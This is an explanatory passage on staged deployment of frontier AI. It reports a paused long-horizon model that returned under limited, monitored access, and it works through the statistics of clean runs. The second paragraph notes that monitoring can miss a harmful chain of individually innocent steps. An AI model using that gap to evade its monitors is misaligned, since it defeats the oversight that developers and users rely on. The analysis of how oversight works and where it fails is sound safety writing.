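Similar stages have begun to appear in frontier AI. In 2026 OpenAI paused a long-horizon model, which works through long, many-step tasks with little supervision, and later brought it back under limited, monitored access. Such a model's operating domain consists of its users, its tools and the length of its tasks. During a pause, the developer can still test the model in closed environments but gets no evidence from ordinary use. Limited access restores some of that evidence while limiting how many runs can go wrong.

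The monitoring does the job of the specialist in the driver's seat. It can miss a series of steps that leads to harm although each step looks innocent, a weakness Cohen and Hutter saw in mentors who only watch. By the same arithmetic as for cars, three thousand clean runs would show that fewer than one run in a thousand goes wrong, provided the monitoring catches the failures and later users set the model the same kind of tasks. Giving it longer tasks or more powerful tools would take it outside the domain of those runs.
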